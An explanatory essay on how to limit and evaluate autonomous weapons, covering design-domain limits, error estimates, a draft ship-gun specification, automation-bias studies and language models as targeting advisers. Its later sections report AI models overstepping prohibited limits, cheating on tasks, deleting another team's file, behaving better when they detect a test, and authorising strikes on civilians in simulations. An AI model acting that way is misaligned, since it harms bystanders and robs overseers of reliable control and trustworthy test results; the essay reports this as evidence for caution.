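SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls the conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work its "operational design domain". Its standard J3016 mentions environment, geography, time of day and features of the road and traffic. For example, the first version of UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, let a car drive itself at up to 60 kilometres an hour on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic.

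A car can check most such conditions itself. It compares its position with a stored map to tell what kind of road it is on. A rain sensor detects bad weather, and software can estimate how far the cameras can see. The car can predict some exits from the domain, such as the end of the motorway, but has to detect others, such as sudden fog, as they happen.

J3016 also classifies systems by what happens at the boundary. At Level 3 the car prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over. Under the UN regulation, that person normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. At Level 4 the car must reach a safe state without help, for example by pulling over. Schraagen warns that sudden handovers can surprise people who have not been following events, so handing control to a weapon's operator at the last moment may add little safety.

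Weapon designers could copy much of this by listing the conditions, giving the weapon a way to detect each one, and deciding what it does when one no longer holds. Holding fire is roughly equivalent to stopping the car. But a ship's gun that holds fire may let a missile through, and a loitering munition that breaks off its attack must still come down somewhere with its warhead. An enemy will also try to deceive the sensors that detect these conditions.

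The most important difference between a self-driving car and an autonomous weapon is that the car can measure most of its domain, while the weapon's domain includes facts its sensors may not be able to detect, such as whether a family is sheltering in a cellar. SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, written with the Red Cross, therefore proposes combining limits on the weapon's parameters, controls on its surroundings, and human supervision.

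### Type of target

Restricting a weapon to objectives that are military by nature reduces the risk that it hits something that has returned to civilian use. Shortening the list of targets also reduces accidental matches, according to *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) by the campaign group Article 36. A target profile for one model of missile launcher will match fewer civilian vehicles than a profile that covers launchers, troop carriers and fuel lorries.

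Engineers can measure how well a weapon distinguishes the targets on its list from other objects with a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability that the weapon will classify each kind of object as each kind of target. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, points out that planners can estimate harm to civilian vehicles if the table includes several kinds of non-target. A regulator could then set a maximum error rate for each kind of protected object, such as one ambulance in 1,000 mistaken for a launcher.

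The limit fails for a tank whose crew is surrendering. The tank is still military by nature and matches the profile, but the attacker is not allowed to kill the crew. The crew may have hung a sheet from the hatch and turned the turret backwards. Designers could program the weapon to spare tanks with reversed turrets, but a crew may also reverse the turret to cover a retreat. Even a white flag is ambiguous. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium interpret it as surrender, while the United States and Canada interpret it as an offer to negotiate. To spare this crew, an army would need to have a person look before the strike or restrict the weapon to uncrewed targets.

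A rule against targeting people needs its own test, which is whether a person alone could ever set off the weapon. Engineers can show that a target profile with a high enough minimum weight or speed excludes people on foot. A weapon that homes in on handheld radios is harder to classify, because its profile describes a signal but somebody is usually holding the radio. The wording the ICRC proposed in August 2026 would probably cover this weapon, because it also bans target profiles that represent people indirectly.

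### Area

A smaller area usually contains fewer objects that the weapon could attack by mistake, and the commander can study it more thoroughly. Planners can define the area by map coordinates and a maximum height. They also need a safety margin. If the weapon's navigation could be off by 100 metres and its fragments can fly 200 metres, it should not attack anything within 300 metres of a village just outside the boundary.

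An enemy can defeat a geographic limit by transmitting false satellite-navigation signals that make the weapon calculate a position inside the permitted area when it is outside. Inertial navigation, which works out position from the weapon's own movements, needs no outside signal, but its errors grow during the flight. A weapon with both systems could stop attacking when their calculated positions differ by more than a set distance.

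The natural area for a ship's gun is a circle around the ship. As the ship moves, the circle moves with it and can come to include an airport without anyone changing a setting. The gun therefore also needs a limit in fixed map coordinates.

### Duration

A time limit reduces the number of protected objects a weapon encounters and limits how old the commander's assessment can become. It is the easiest limit to measure, as long as the clock starts at the last check of the area.

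A time limit should also count the time a weapon spends waiting. Otherwise, a drone limited to two hours of flying time could land beside a road, switch off its motor and wait there for three days.

Even a short time limit fails if circumstances change quickly. If a ceasefire begins or a bus full of evacuees arrives ten minutes into a two-hour search, the weapon still has almost two hours to attack.

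### Number of engagements

A cap on engagements can limit how many times a weapon repeats a mistake, although it can't prevent the first one. Software that mistakes one school bus for a troop carrier may do the same with the next.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions contains a similar limit. The ICRC explains that the ban does not cover a weapon that carries at most nine explosive submunitions if each one seeks out and attacks only one object and can electronically destroy and deactivate itself. To set such a limit for an autonomous weapon, states would first have to agree on what counts as one engagement, since a gun may fire several bursts at the same missile.

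A cap on each weapon is inadequate if an army launches many at once, because fifty munitions with one warhead each can still make fifty mistakes. Jacques writes that munitions flying the same path in the same direction will tend to misidentify the same objects, and recommends different approach angles to reduce this. An overall cap would be safer, especially if the next group could not launch until somebody had checked what the previous group hit.

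The Red Cross also worries about the scale of attacks by weapons aimed at people. A swarm that cannot recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers may keep striking them until nobody survives, which could violate the ban on fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

Caps on engagements are less suitable for a defensive gun. If another missile approaches after the gun has used its last permitted engagement, the gun cannot fire and the crew may die.

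### Presence of civilians

Keeping a weapon away from civilians would solve much of the problem, because it reduces both mistaken attacks and harm to people near a lawful target. But it is also the hardest limit to measure. "No civilians present" could mean that nobody saw any in the past hour or that nobody lives within two kilometres.

The 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons uses a rougher test, restricting attacks within a "concentration of civilians", which includes inhabited towns, refugee camps and columns of evacuees. Lawyers know this term, but a limit based on it would not protect a farmhouse standing alone.

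Eklund's report for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, lists control of the context separately from understanding the environment. Soldiers can control who enters a piece of ground by fencing it off. If they photograph it from the air instead, they know only who was visible at that moment, so they have to keep looking.

An aerial survey can also fail because people hide. A count of people outdoors misses families sheltering in cellars, and families are more likely to shelter there when the fighting is heavier. An officer could therefore conclude that an area is empty when its inhabitants are indoors because it is too dangerous to go outside.

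### Human supervision

A supervisor can stop an attack when the weapon makes a mistake or circumstances change after activation. How much this helps depends partly on the time available, which engineers can measure. A munition that dives at 50 metres a second from 1,000 metres away reaches its target in 20 seconds. If the video arrives two seconds late and the supervisor needs ten seconds to recognise that the target is a bus, eight seconds remain for the order to reach the weapon and take effect. At 100 metres a second, the dive takes ten seconds, and the supervisor recognises the bus two seconds after impact.

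A useful standard would set a minimum warning time, a maximum number of weapons per supervisor and a minimum success rate in drills. It should also require the weapon to hold fire when it loses its link to the supervisor. Otherwise, the weapon could fire unsupervised once an enemy jams the signal.

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS would have allowed a self-destruct mechanism in place of a supervisor. The ICRC would accept such a mechanism only where effective supervision is not feasible.

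### No changes to parameters in the field

If a weapon can change its own target profile, area or required confidence, it may no longer be the weapon that people tested. Engineers can check for changes with a cryptographic checksum, a short code calculated from the program and its settings. If either has changed, the code will almost certainly differ from the approved one.

A change that improves a weapon's military performance can make it much more dangerous. In *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005) calculated the best threshold for a munition to use, meaning how closely an object must match a target before the munition attacks it. The munition has a single warhead and searches for one real target among false ones. If nothing limits attacks on false targets, it has the best chance of hitting the real one if it accepts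 weaker and weaker matches as the flight goes on. Just before the end, it would attack anything it met. Kish and colleagues call this tactic "go for broke". It makes sense if an unused warhead has no value, but it would be disastrous for a village at the end of the route.

An army would lose little by keeping the threshold fixed. In the same example, changing the threshold during the flight was at most 3.4 percent better than the best fixed threshold under the same limit on mistakes. If people approved a schedule of threshold changes before launch, the weapon would still comply with a ban on modifying itself, but reviewers would need to check the whole schedule and not only the threshold at launch.

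Fixed settings also fail when the battlefield changes. If a weapon's target profile describes a type of tank and friendly troops start using captured tanks of that type, the weapon will attack those troops.

### Enforcement by design and by orders

A navy can order crews to switch a gun to manual within 50 kilometres of an airport, or have the gun built to switch automatically. An order can cover anything a person can observe, including a surrender. But the crew has to remember it under pressure, and the Phalanx accidents during exercises happened when crews did not follow procedures. A built-in limit works without anyone remembering it, but only if the weapon can measure the condition that triggers it.

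A geofence is a boundary stored in the weapon. Before arming the warhead, a unit separate from the target-recognition software would compare the weapon's position with the boundary. If the position were outside or uncertain, the warhead would stay unarmed. This would protect a bus outside the boundary even if the software mistook it for a target.

Timers can work in several ways. A self-destruct mechanism blows up the weapon. Self-neutralisation makes it inoperable but leaves the explosive in place, so somebody still has to clear it. Self-deactivation happens when a part the weapon needs, such as its battery, runs out. This last method is an attractive backup because it needs no command or working switch.

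For over a century, states have used mechanisms that automatically disable weapons. A 1907 Hague convention required unanchored naval contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. The Red Cross cites the convention as a precedent for autonomous weapons.

| Limit | Device that could enforce it | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Target profile with a minimum confidence | Notice surrender |
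| Area | Geofence | Choose the boundary and watch for false navigation signals |
| Duration | Timer, or a battery that runs down | Stop the weapon early if circumstances change |
| Number of engagements | Counter, or a single warhead | Limit the total for the operation |
| Presence of civilians | Fence around the area, or sensors that catch some cases | Survey the area and keep watching it |
| Human supervision | Automatic hold when the link fails | Watch, understand and intervene in time |
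| No change to parameters | Locked memory and a checksum | Review the settings when the enemy or the surroundings change |

How well a built-in limit holds also depends on who can change it. If the crew can redraw a geofence in the field, it restricts them little more than an order would, except that an alarm warns them of a breach. One solution is to let the crew narrow a limit but allow only a higher headquarters to widen it. Widening a limit would then take longer in an emergency, so some commanders would want an override.

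The ICRC argues that a device such as a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself fulfil the legal duty to take precautions. Article 36 also cautions against treating such mechanisms as a solution in themselves. This seems right, because a weapon with a perfect timer can still attack the wrong target before time runs out.

### Estimating the number of mistakes

A simple formula helps to compare the limits:

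expected wrongful engagements = rate at which the weapon meets protected objects × hours of operation × chance of mistaking one for a target

"Expected" means the average over many uses. The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon.

| | Ship's gun in mid-ocean | Munition searching over land |
|---|---|---|
| Protected objects met per hour | 0.01 | 100 |
| Hours of operation | 0.5 | 2 |
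| Chance of mistaking one | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Expected wrongful engagements | 0.000005 | 2 |

The gun would make one mistake in about 200,000 activations. The munition would average two mistakes per flight if it had enough warheads to keep attacking, about 400,000 times as many per use. The rate of encounters accounts for a factor of 10,000, the chance of a mistake in each encounter for a factor of 10, and the operating time for only a factor of 4.

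With a single warhead, the munition can make at most one mistake. If it meets no real targets, the chance that it makes a mistake within two hours is 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%. If it also finds and attacks real targets at an average rate of one an hour, the same rate at which it would make mistakes, its only attack is equally likely to be right or wrong. The chance that it attacks something within two hours is then 98%, so the chance of a wrongful attack is about 49%, which is still far too high for most purposes.

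The next table changes one thing at a time for the munition. Only the row on engagements includes a cap.

| Change | Expected wrongful engagements |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Search for one hour instead of two | 1 |
| Allow only one engagement | Up to 0.86 |
| Reduce the chance of a mistake to 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Avoid the road where 95% of the encounters would occur | 0.1 |
| Search a desert, with one protected object every ten hours | 0.002 |

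Where the weapon searches makes the most difference, and this is also true of the gun. If the ship sails into a strait where the gun detects 20 airliners an hour, and its chance of mistaking one for a target stays at 0.001, the result rises to 0.01, or one mistake in 100 activations. The unchanged gun is then 2,000 times more dangerous to protected aircraft.

Setting a weapon to require a closer match before it attacks reduces mistakes, but usually means missing more real targets. The loss may be small. In an example by Kish and colleagues, a munition would encounter an average of about 25 false targets on a full flight. The threshold that maximizes hits on the real target results in a hit 54% of the time and an attack on a false target 32% of the time. A stricter threshold lowers the success rate by six percentage points, to 48%, but cuts the rate of false attacks by more than a third, to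 20%.

An average error rate can also hide which objects are most at risk. Suppose 90 of the 100 protected objects are cars, 0.1% of which the weapon mistakes for targets, and ten are lorries, 9% of which it mistakes for targets. It would still make about one mistake an hour, but lorries would account for 0.9 mistakes an hour and cars for only 0.09. Closing the lorry route would therefore prevent ten times as many mistakes as keeping every car out. Jacques calculates the total in this way, multiplying the density of each kind of object by the chance of attacking it and adding up the results.

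Armies have their own reasons to care about these errors, since a munition that hits a false target cannot hit the real one. Suppose a munition searches 50 square kilometres, correctly identifies 80% of the targets it meets and destroys 80% of those it attacks. By Jacques's formula, it succeeds about 62% of the time at a rate of one false attack per 1,000 square kilometres, but only 13% of the time at one per 10 square kilometres. Jacques writes that earlier studies found this rate to be the most critical factor in the success of such weapons.

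### Which numbers nobody knows well

The time is the only input a commander knows precisely. Testers can estimate the chance of a mistake by mounting the sensor on an aircraft and flying it over test objects without releasing the weapon, but the estimate may not hold in untested conditions.

How often a weapon encounters false targets depends on both the target and the terrain. In Jacques's example, a search for a Scud missile launcher in the desert will produce far fewer false attacks than a search for a command van around a highway junction. In a war, a count of false targets in an area may also be out of date within a week.

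If the true rate and the true chance could each be ten times higher or lower than the planner's estimate, the munition's result before any cap could be anywhere from 0.02 to 200. Approving the flight on the central estimate of 2 would be reckless, and shortening the search by half an hour would not make approval much better. A planner who cannot measure the rate should use a pessimistic figure or choose a place where even a pessimistic figure is low.

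The formula also leaves out people near a lawful target, so planners must assess harm to them separately. The formula can include surrendering crews if planners count them as protected. Suppose a weapon encounters one tank an hour for two hours, one tank in 50 has a surrendering crew, and the weapon cannot detect the surrender. The expected number of attacks on surrendering crews is 1 × 2 × 0.02, or 0.04, even if the weapon recognises tanks perfectly.

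### A draft specification for a ship's gun

These rules would govern the automatic mode of a gun that defends a ship against missiles in mid-ocean. The numbers are illustrative, and a navy would have to replace them with figures from its own tests and traffic records.

1. **Targets.** The gun may fire only at airborne objects that approach at 200 to 1,000 metres a second on a path that will pass within 100 metres of the ship. An operator must fire at boats and helicopters manually.
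2. **Place.** The ship must be more than 100 kilometres from any coast. The navigation system warns the crew ten minutes before the ship reaches this line and switches the gun to manual when it crosses.
3. **Friendly forces.** No other ship may be within ten kilometres in the direction of fire. The crew blocks the gun from firing into any sector that a friendly aircraft will use to approach.
4. **Civilians.** Before activation, an officer checks for civilian aircraft within 60 kilometres that are descending or off their expected routes. At 250 metres a second, such an aircraft would take four minutes to reach the ship. If one appears later, the officer blocks its sector or switches to manual.
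5. **Time.** Automatic mode ends after 30 minutes unless the officer repeats the check and renews it. It does not end while the gun is engaging a target.
6. **Engagements.** The gun may use one magazine. After reloading, the officer must activate it again.
7. **Supervision.** One officer watches the display, has no other duties and can stop the gun with a single switch. The navy tests in drills how quickly officers do this.
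8. **Settings.** The crew may narrow any limit, but only fleet headquarters may widen one. The gun stays in manual if its checksum does not match the approved version.
9. **Records.** The gun stores its radar readings, its settings and the crew's actions for every activation.

The rule on friendly forces depends most on people, because a friendly jet can match the target profile and is safe only if the crew has blocked its sector. The navy could also program the gun not to fire at anything that identifies itself as friendly when queried. That would protect most friendly jets, but not one with a broken transponder.

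Captains would probably object to the rule on place, because a missile can arrive just after the gun has switched to manual. The navy could let a captain restore automatic mode for ten minutes and record the reason. But a captain who expects an attack near a coast could keep renewing the override, and the gun would operate automatically in the waters that the rule excludes. To prevent this, the specification could allow one override per day and require headquarters to approve any more.

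## How well do people and machines judge in practice?

The draft rules for a ship's gun depend on an officer to check for civilian aircraft, watch the display and stop the gun in time. Supporters of human judgement assume that officers actually do this, while supporters of machines assume that a machine could do it better. Researchers have tested both assumptions, though mostly in surveys and simulations.

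### Taking advice from a machine

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones in pictures. Participants practised on five pictures, learning after each whether they were right. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft with some features hidden. After most answers, they received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

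Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. They did so more often on harder pictures, and less often if they had done well during practice. People with a middling level of knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. Their estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most.

It was reasonable for many participants to change their answers when given advice, because the average participant got barely more than half of the practice pictures right, about as many as by guessing. The switching rate measures how much people relied on advice, but not how often it misled them.

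In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) counted the errors separately. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

| | Comparable public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
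| Estimated chance of switching to the AI's wrong answer | 18% | 8% |
| Share agreeing that AI is more accurate than people, minus share disagreeing | +27 points | −7 points |

The estimates in the middle row are for the easier pictures, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. They allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the public. This is encouraging for armies that rely on trained supervisors, although Kahn and colleagues cannot prove that training caused the difference between the groups.

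They also conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice, because both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is doubtful because the advice was correct in only about half of the trials, so participants would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count apparently includes people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right.

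The experiment also differs from a real operations room in ways that probably made the participants look more careful. They had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 started from the computer's classification. The advice was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A supervisor may therefore become less careful as a weapon becomes more reliable.

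The only mistake participants could make was following bad advice. The supervisor of an autonomous weapon is more likely to err by doing nothing because the machine has given no warning. The experiment did not measure that error, so its results apply better to decision-support software than to an officer watching a ship's gun.

People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

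### When approval becomes a formality

There is much less public evidence from real operations. The best-known case is Lavender, a program that Israel has used in Gaza to search data on suspected combatants and recommend targets. According to early reports, operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, and that the way Israel used Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders had accepted.

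Suppose a program is 90% confident that each of 1,000 people belongs on a list. If that confidence is well founded, about 100 of them are there by mistake. Analysts can find those 100 only if they have information the program lacked, and a longer look at the same data may not help. An army could therefore give its analysts plenty of time and still have them approve nearly everything. In that case, the commanders exercised the important judgement when they set how confident the program had to be to list someone.

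The American Maven system raises a similar worry about attention. According to Kahn and colleagues, an Army corps used it before 2026 to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with twenty people instead of more than two thousand. If the number of targets was the same, each target would get about a hundredth of the human working time. The software may have replaced clerical work and left the checking to people, so this does not prove that anyone approved targets without looking. In the 2026 war against Iran, US commanders reportedly received information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

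Outsiders could judge such cases better if armies published how long operators spend on each recommendation and how many they reject. A low rejection rate alone would not show a problem, since the recommendations might be good. Armies could also plant known errors among the recommendations during drills and count how many the operators catch.

### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin compares machines with soldiers as they actually behave. He cites a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had hit or kicked civilians or damaged their property when it was not necessary, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to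 mistreat civilians.

Arkin expects robots to do better than soldiers for several reasons. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure of a target. It feels no fear or anger. It need not repeat the human mistake of forcing new information to fit existing beliefs, which may have contributed to the Vincennes disaster. It might also combine information from more sensors than a soldier could, and report abuses by the soldiers around it. Arkin is convinced that machines can behave more ethically than soldiers, but says it is too early to tell whether his project will succeed.

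Some of these advantages do not require autonomy. A drone's remote pilot is also out of danger and can wait. A machine's lack of anger should prevent some deliberate cruelty, but not mistakes in identifying targets.

Arkin's list of reasons why people kill civilians also includes ethnic cleansing, punishment and forcing a population to comply. These are often leaders' policies. A robot would not share its leaders' hatred, but it would carry out their orders unless its rules forbade them and the leaders left those rules in place.

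### The ethical governor

Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech tried to build such rules into a program called the ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine at a safe speed. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. The prototype works as follows:

1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is in the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
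2. It compares these with prohibitions from the law of war and from the mission's rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may fire. If a prohibition applies, it blocks the attack and reports the reason.
3. It looks for a rule that requires the attack, and holds fire if there is none.
4. It searches through weapons and release points for an effective combination that harms the fewest civilians. It blocks the attack if the expected harm is still too high for a target of that military importance.

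In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because it treated the cemetery as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a bomb release point that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. Its settings allowed a low level of civilian harm for that target.

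The governor's reasoning is easy to follow, but most of the difficulty is in its inputs. The designers assumed that sensors would identify targets accurately and with a reliable measure of confidence. They also invented the weapon data and the table of acceptable harm. Before a real mission, officers would have to decide how important a convoy was and how many deaths attacking it would justify. The program would then apply their judgement to cases they had never seen.

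The third step does not allow the freedom not to shoot that Shany and Shereshevsky defend. In the second simulation, a rule required the governor to engage enemy convoys, so it could have spared one on grounds of mercy only if someone had written a rule for that too.

Schieman (2022) argues in *LAWS and the Law* that following laws is far more demanding than people tend to assume. Rules come in many kinds, their words vary in meaning, and applying them may require reasoning about a whole situation. A rule against bombing near a hospital is easy to write, but a program applying it must determine whether a tent full of wounded people is a hospital and what distance counts as near.

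### DARPA's attempt to measure judgement

Until recently, there was no agreed way to compare such systems. DARPA (2024), the Pentagon's research agency, awarded seven contracts under its ASIMOV programme to develop ways to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. The contractors do not build the weapons or their algorithms. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said "we don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

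*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes a way to grade weapons. A weapon would get a 0 if its proposed use was illegal, a 1 if it met the minimum that a military lawyer would accept, and a higher number for doing better. Letters would mark abilities beyond what the law requires, such as deliberately reducing civilian harm further. The paper reuses the example of the convoy and the taxi but gives no test results.

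Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *REBAR*, did run a test, also with DARPA money. They had a simulated drone search for targets, such as a mobile radar, in 215 settings that varied in the number and proximity of civilians, among other things. The drone recognised objects well and usually accomplished its mission, but it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back, even in easy settings. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy the drone where civilians are likely to be.

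The drone ran a simple search program, and the conditions that Diller and colleagues list for engaging a target concern only how well the drone has identified it. A designer could add a condition about bystanders, so the result does not show that machines in general cannot show restraint. It does show that success in finding targets is no evidence of restraint, so testers have to measure the two separately. Diller and colleagues did not put soldiers through the same scenes, so their test cannot support or refute Arkin's claim that machines would do better than soldiers.

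Their scoring can also mislead. Each test has a difficulty from 0 to 100, and the combined score is the lowest difficulty among the tests the system passed. A separate confidence figure gives the share of tests it passed. In their worked example, a system that passes tests of difficulty 30, 50 and 80 scores 30, with 100% confidence. If it fails the easiest test, its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to about 66%, so a commander who looked only at the score would prefer a system that failed a test to one that passed all three.

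### Language models as targeting advisers

Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can discuss a surrender or a disputed target, which the ethical governor could not. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three of them choose actions in 90 simulated crises. All three, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, attacked civilian objects. The choice of model made a large difference, with LLaMA 3.1 averaging 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaging 0.90.

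The models also accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on. Drinkall's measure of expected civilian casualties rose from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. This counts against the argument that machines will behave better because they have no fear or anger, since these models presumably had neither and still became less restrained.

All three are now old. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on 136 military scenarios, and every model broke the law of war in some of them. Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27%. The most advanced models avoided the worst errors but sometimes misjudged proportionality when they had to balance several military aims. Small models that can run on portable equipment frequently authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without identifying them as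 protected. A drone without a radio link has to carry its own computer, which may have room only for a small model.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models on 519 questions based on US military law and ethics rules, and also found large differences between the models. Neither test covers the leading models of December 2026, which may well do better.

Models that score better on written questions might still judge poorly in a real weapon. A test question may include the fact that a building is a hospital, but a weapon has to identify the hospital from a blurred picture. A model that answers a question about a rule correctly may also fail to follow that rule when it acts.

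### Whether general models keep to their instructions

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has looked for such failures in its evaluations, where it counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Its counts are lower bounds because the automated monitor that searches the records may miss cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in cybersecurity tests but carried them out anyway, and Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

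Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary computer tasks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

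Cawley (2026) quotes the warning that gives *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* its title, but the percentages do not carry over directly to weapons. The test's 25 scenarios all involve work on computers, and none involves identifying a vehicle or a surrendering soldier. A weapon might cheat less often because it has fewer ways to do so, or more often because war differs so much from its training.

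An agent that deletes another team's file has done what someone asked in a way nobody wanted, and the general lesson probably carries over to weapons. A weapon ordered to clear a road of enemy vehicles could make the same kind of mistake by attacking everything on the road. Even a violation rate of 0.8% would be serious. If it applied to each of 100 independent missions, the chance of at least one violation would be 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%.

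Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and the post calls its findings very tentative. If the effect is real, a low rate of cheating in an obvious test is weak evidence about what the model will do elsewhere.

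### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Reliability was also at issue when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of Claude, which would have included fully autonomous weapons. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected that current models were too unreliable for such weapons. A sufficiently reliable model would presumably remove that objection. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026), Anthropic's position was that Claude could help America fight its wars but could not kill without human involvement.

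The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's limits created unacceptable operational uncertainty, and it designated the company a "supply-chain risk" (Mills, 2026, *Judge Blocks Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic Over AI Use*). Its concern has some force, since a commander needs to know that a tool will not refuse a task halfway through an operation. Anthropic was therefore worried about relying on a model it could not predict, while the Pentagon was worried about relying on a supplier whose restrictions it could not predict.

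Anthropic sued in March, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in Northern California, ruled that the company's designation as a supply chain risk was "illegal and baseless". *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products and called the designation unlawful retaliation. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). But the government could not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with it.

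On 25 September another court, a federal appeals court, upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic from military contracts, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This was presumably the decision in a narrower case that Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reports was still pending in Washington in August.

The lawsuits concern what the government may do to a company that refuses its terms, not whether a language model is reliable enough to control a weapon. Evidence from Gray Swan and AISI partly supports Amodei's caution, but neither tested a model in a weapon.

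### Whether human-like judgement would be enough

Suppose a future machine had human-like judgement, meaning it could weigh circumstances, doubt and reasons as well as a person can. If it acted for moral reasons, it would answer Purves and colleagues' argument against autonomous weapons. It might also answer part of Shany and Shereshevsky's argument, because it could choose to spare someone. It would probably not satisfy Asaro, since it would still not be mortal.

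Sparrow's argument about responsibility would become stronger, because it applies to machines that make their own decisions, as this one would. Nobody could answer for what it did unless people could fairly hold the machine itself responsible.

Those who think existing law is enough might welcome a machine that weighs reasons for itself, provided it obeyed the law. But the Pentagon's directive requires human judgement over the use of force, so a commander would still have to decide where to send the machine. That might be harder, because the machine could reach a conclusion the commander did not foresee.

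Governments that vary the requirement for human judgement with the context could relax it near civilians if the machine recognised civilians as well as a soldier does. They would have to persuade the ICRC, which wants a person to determine that each strike is lawful, however good the machine is. The Geneva text of September 2026 also refers to "human judgment", which by definition a machine cannot supply.

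The proposal to exempt narrow systems would not cover a machine with human-like judgement. The exemption depends on people having worked through the possible situations beforehand, and such a machine would be most useful in situations that nobody had worked through.

### Clearing a more capable model for use

A general model can be better than a narrow system at nearly every task and still be harder to approve. A ship's gun can only fire or hold fire, and reviewers can check which readings make it fire. A general model controlling several drones could also make plans, divide the work, send messages and interpret its orders. Reviewers would need evidence about all these abilities, including in combinations nobody had thought to test.

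*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) identifies two abilities of agents built on language models that are especially hard to review. First, such an agent can decide for itself when to request human input, whereas an ordinary system does so at points its designers have set, such as when its confidence falls below a threshold. Second, the agent can interpret the rules it is supposed to follow. If an officer ordered it to consult an operator "if civilians may be present", the agent would decide what counts as a sign of civilians, and the officer might never learn how it had decided.

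Testing is also less informative for such a model, because it may recognise a test and behave better there than in use. A set of thresholds gives the same result for the same readings whether or not anyone is testing it. New versions of a model can also differ sharply. In peralice's test, the rate of cheating without the warning line fell from 57% to 34% between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so a navy that had approved the older version could not assume that its test results applied to the newer one.

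A lower rate of misbehaviour does not necessarily mean less danger. AISI warns that cheating could have worse consequences as models become more capable, even if the rate stays the same, because the models may find methods that do more harm and are harder to detect.

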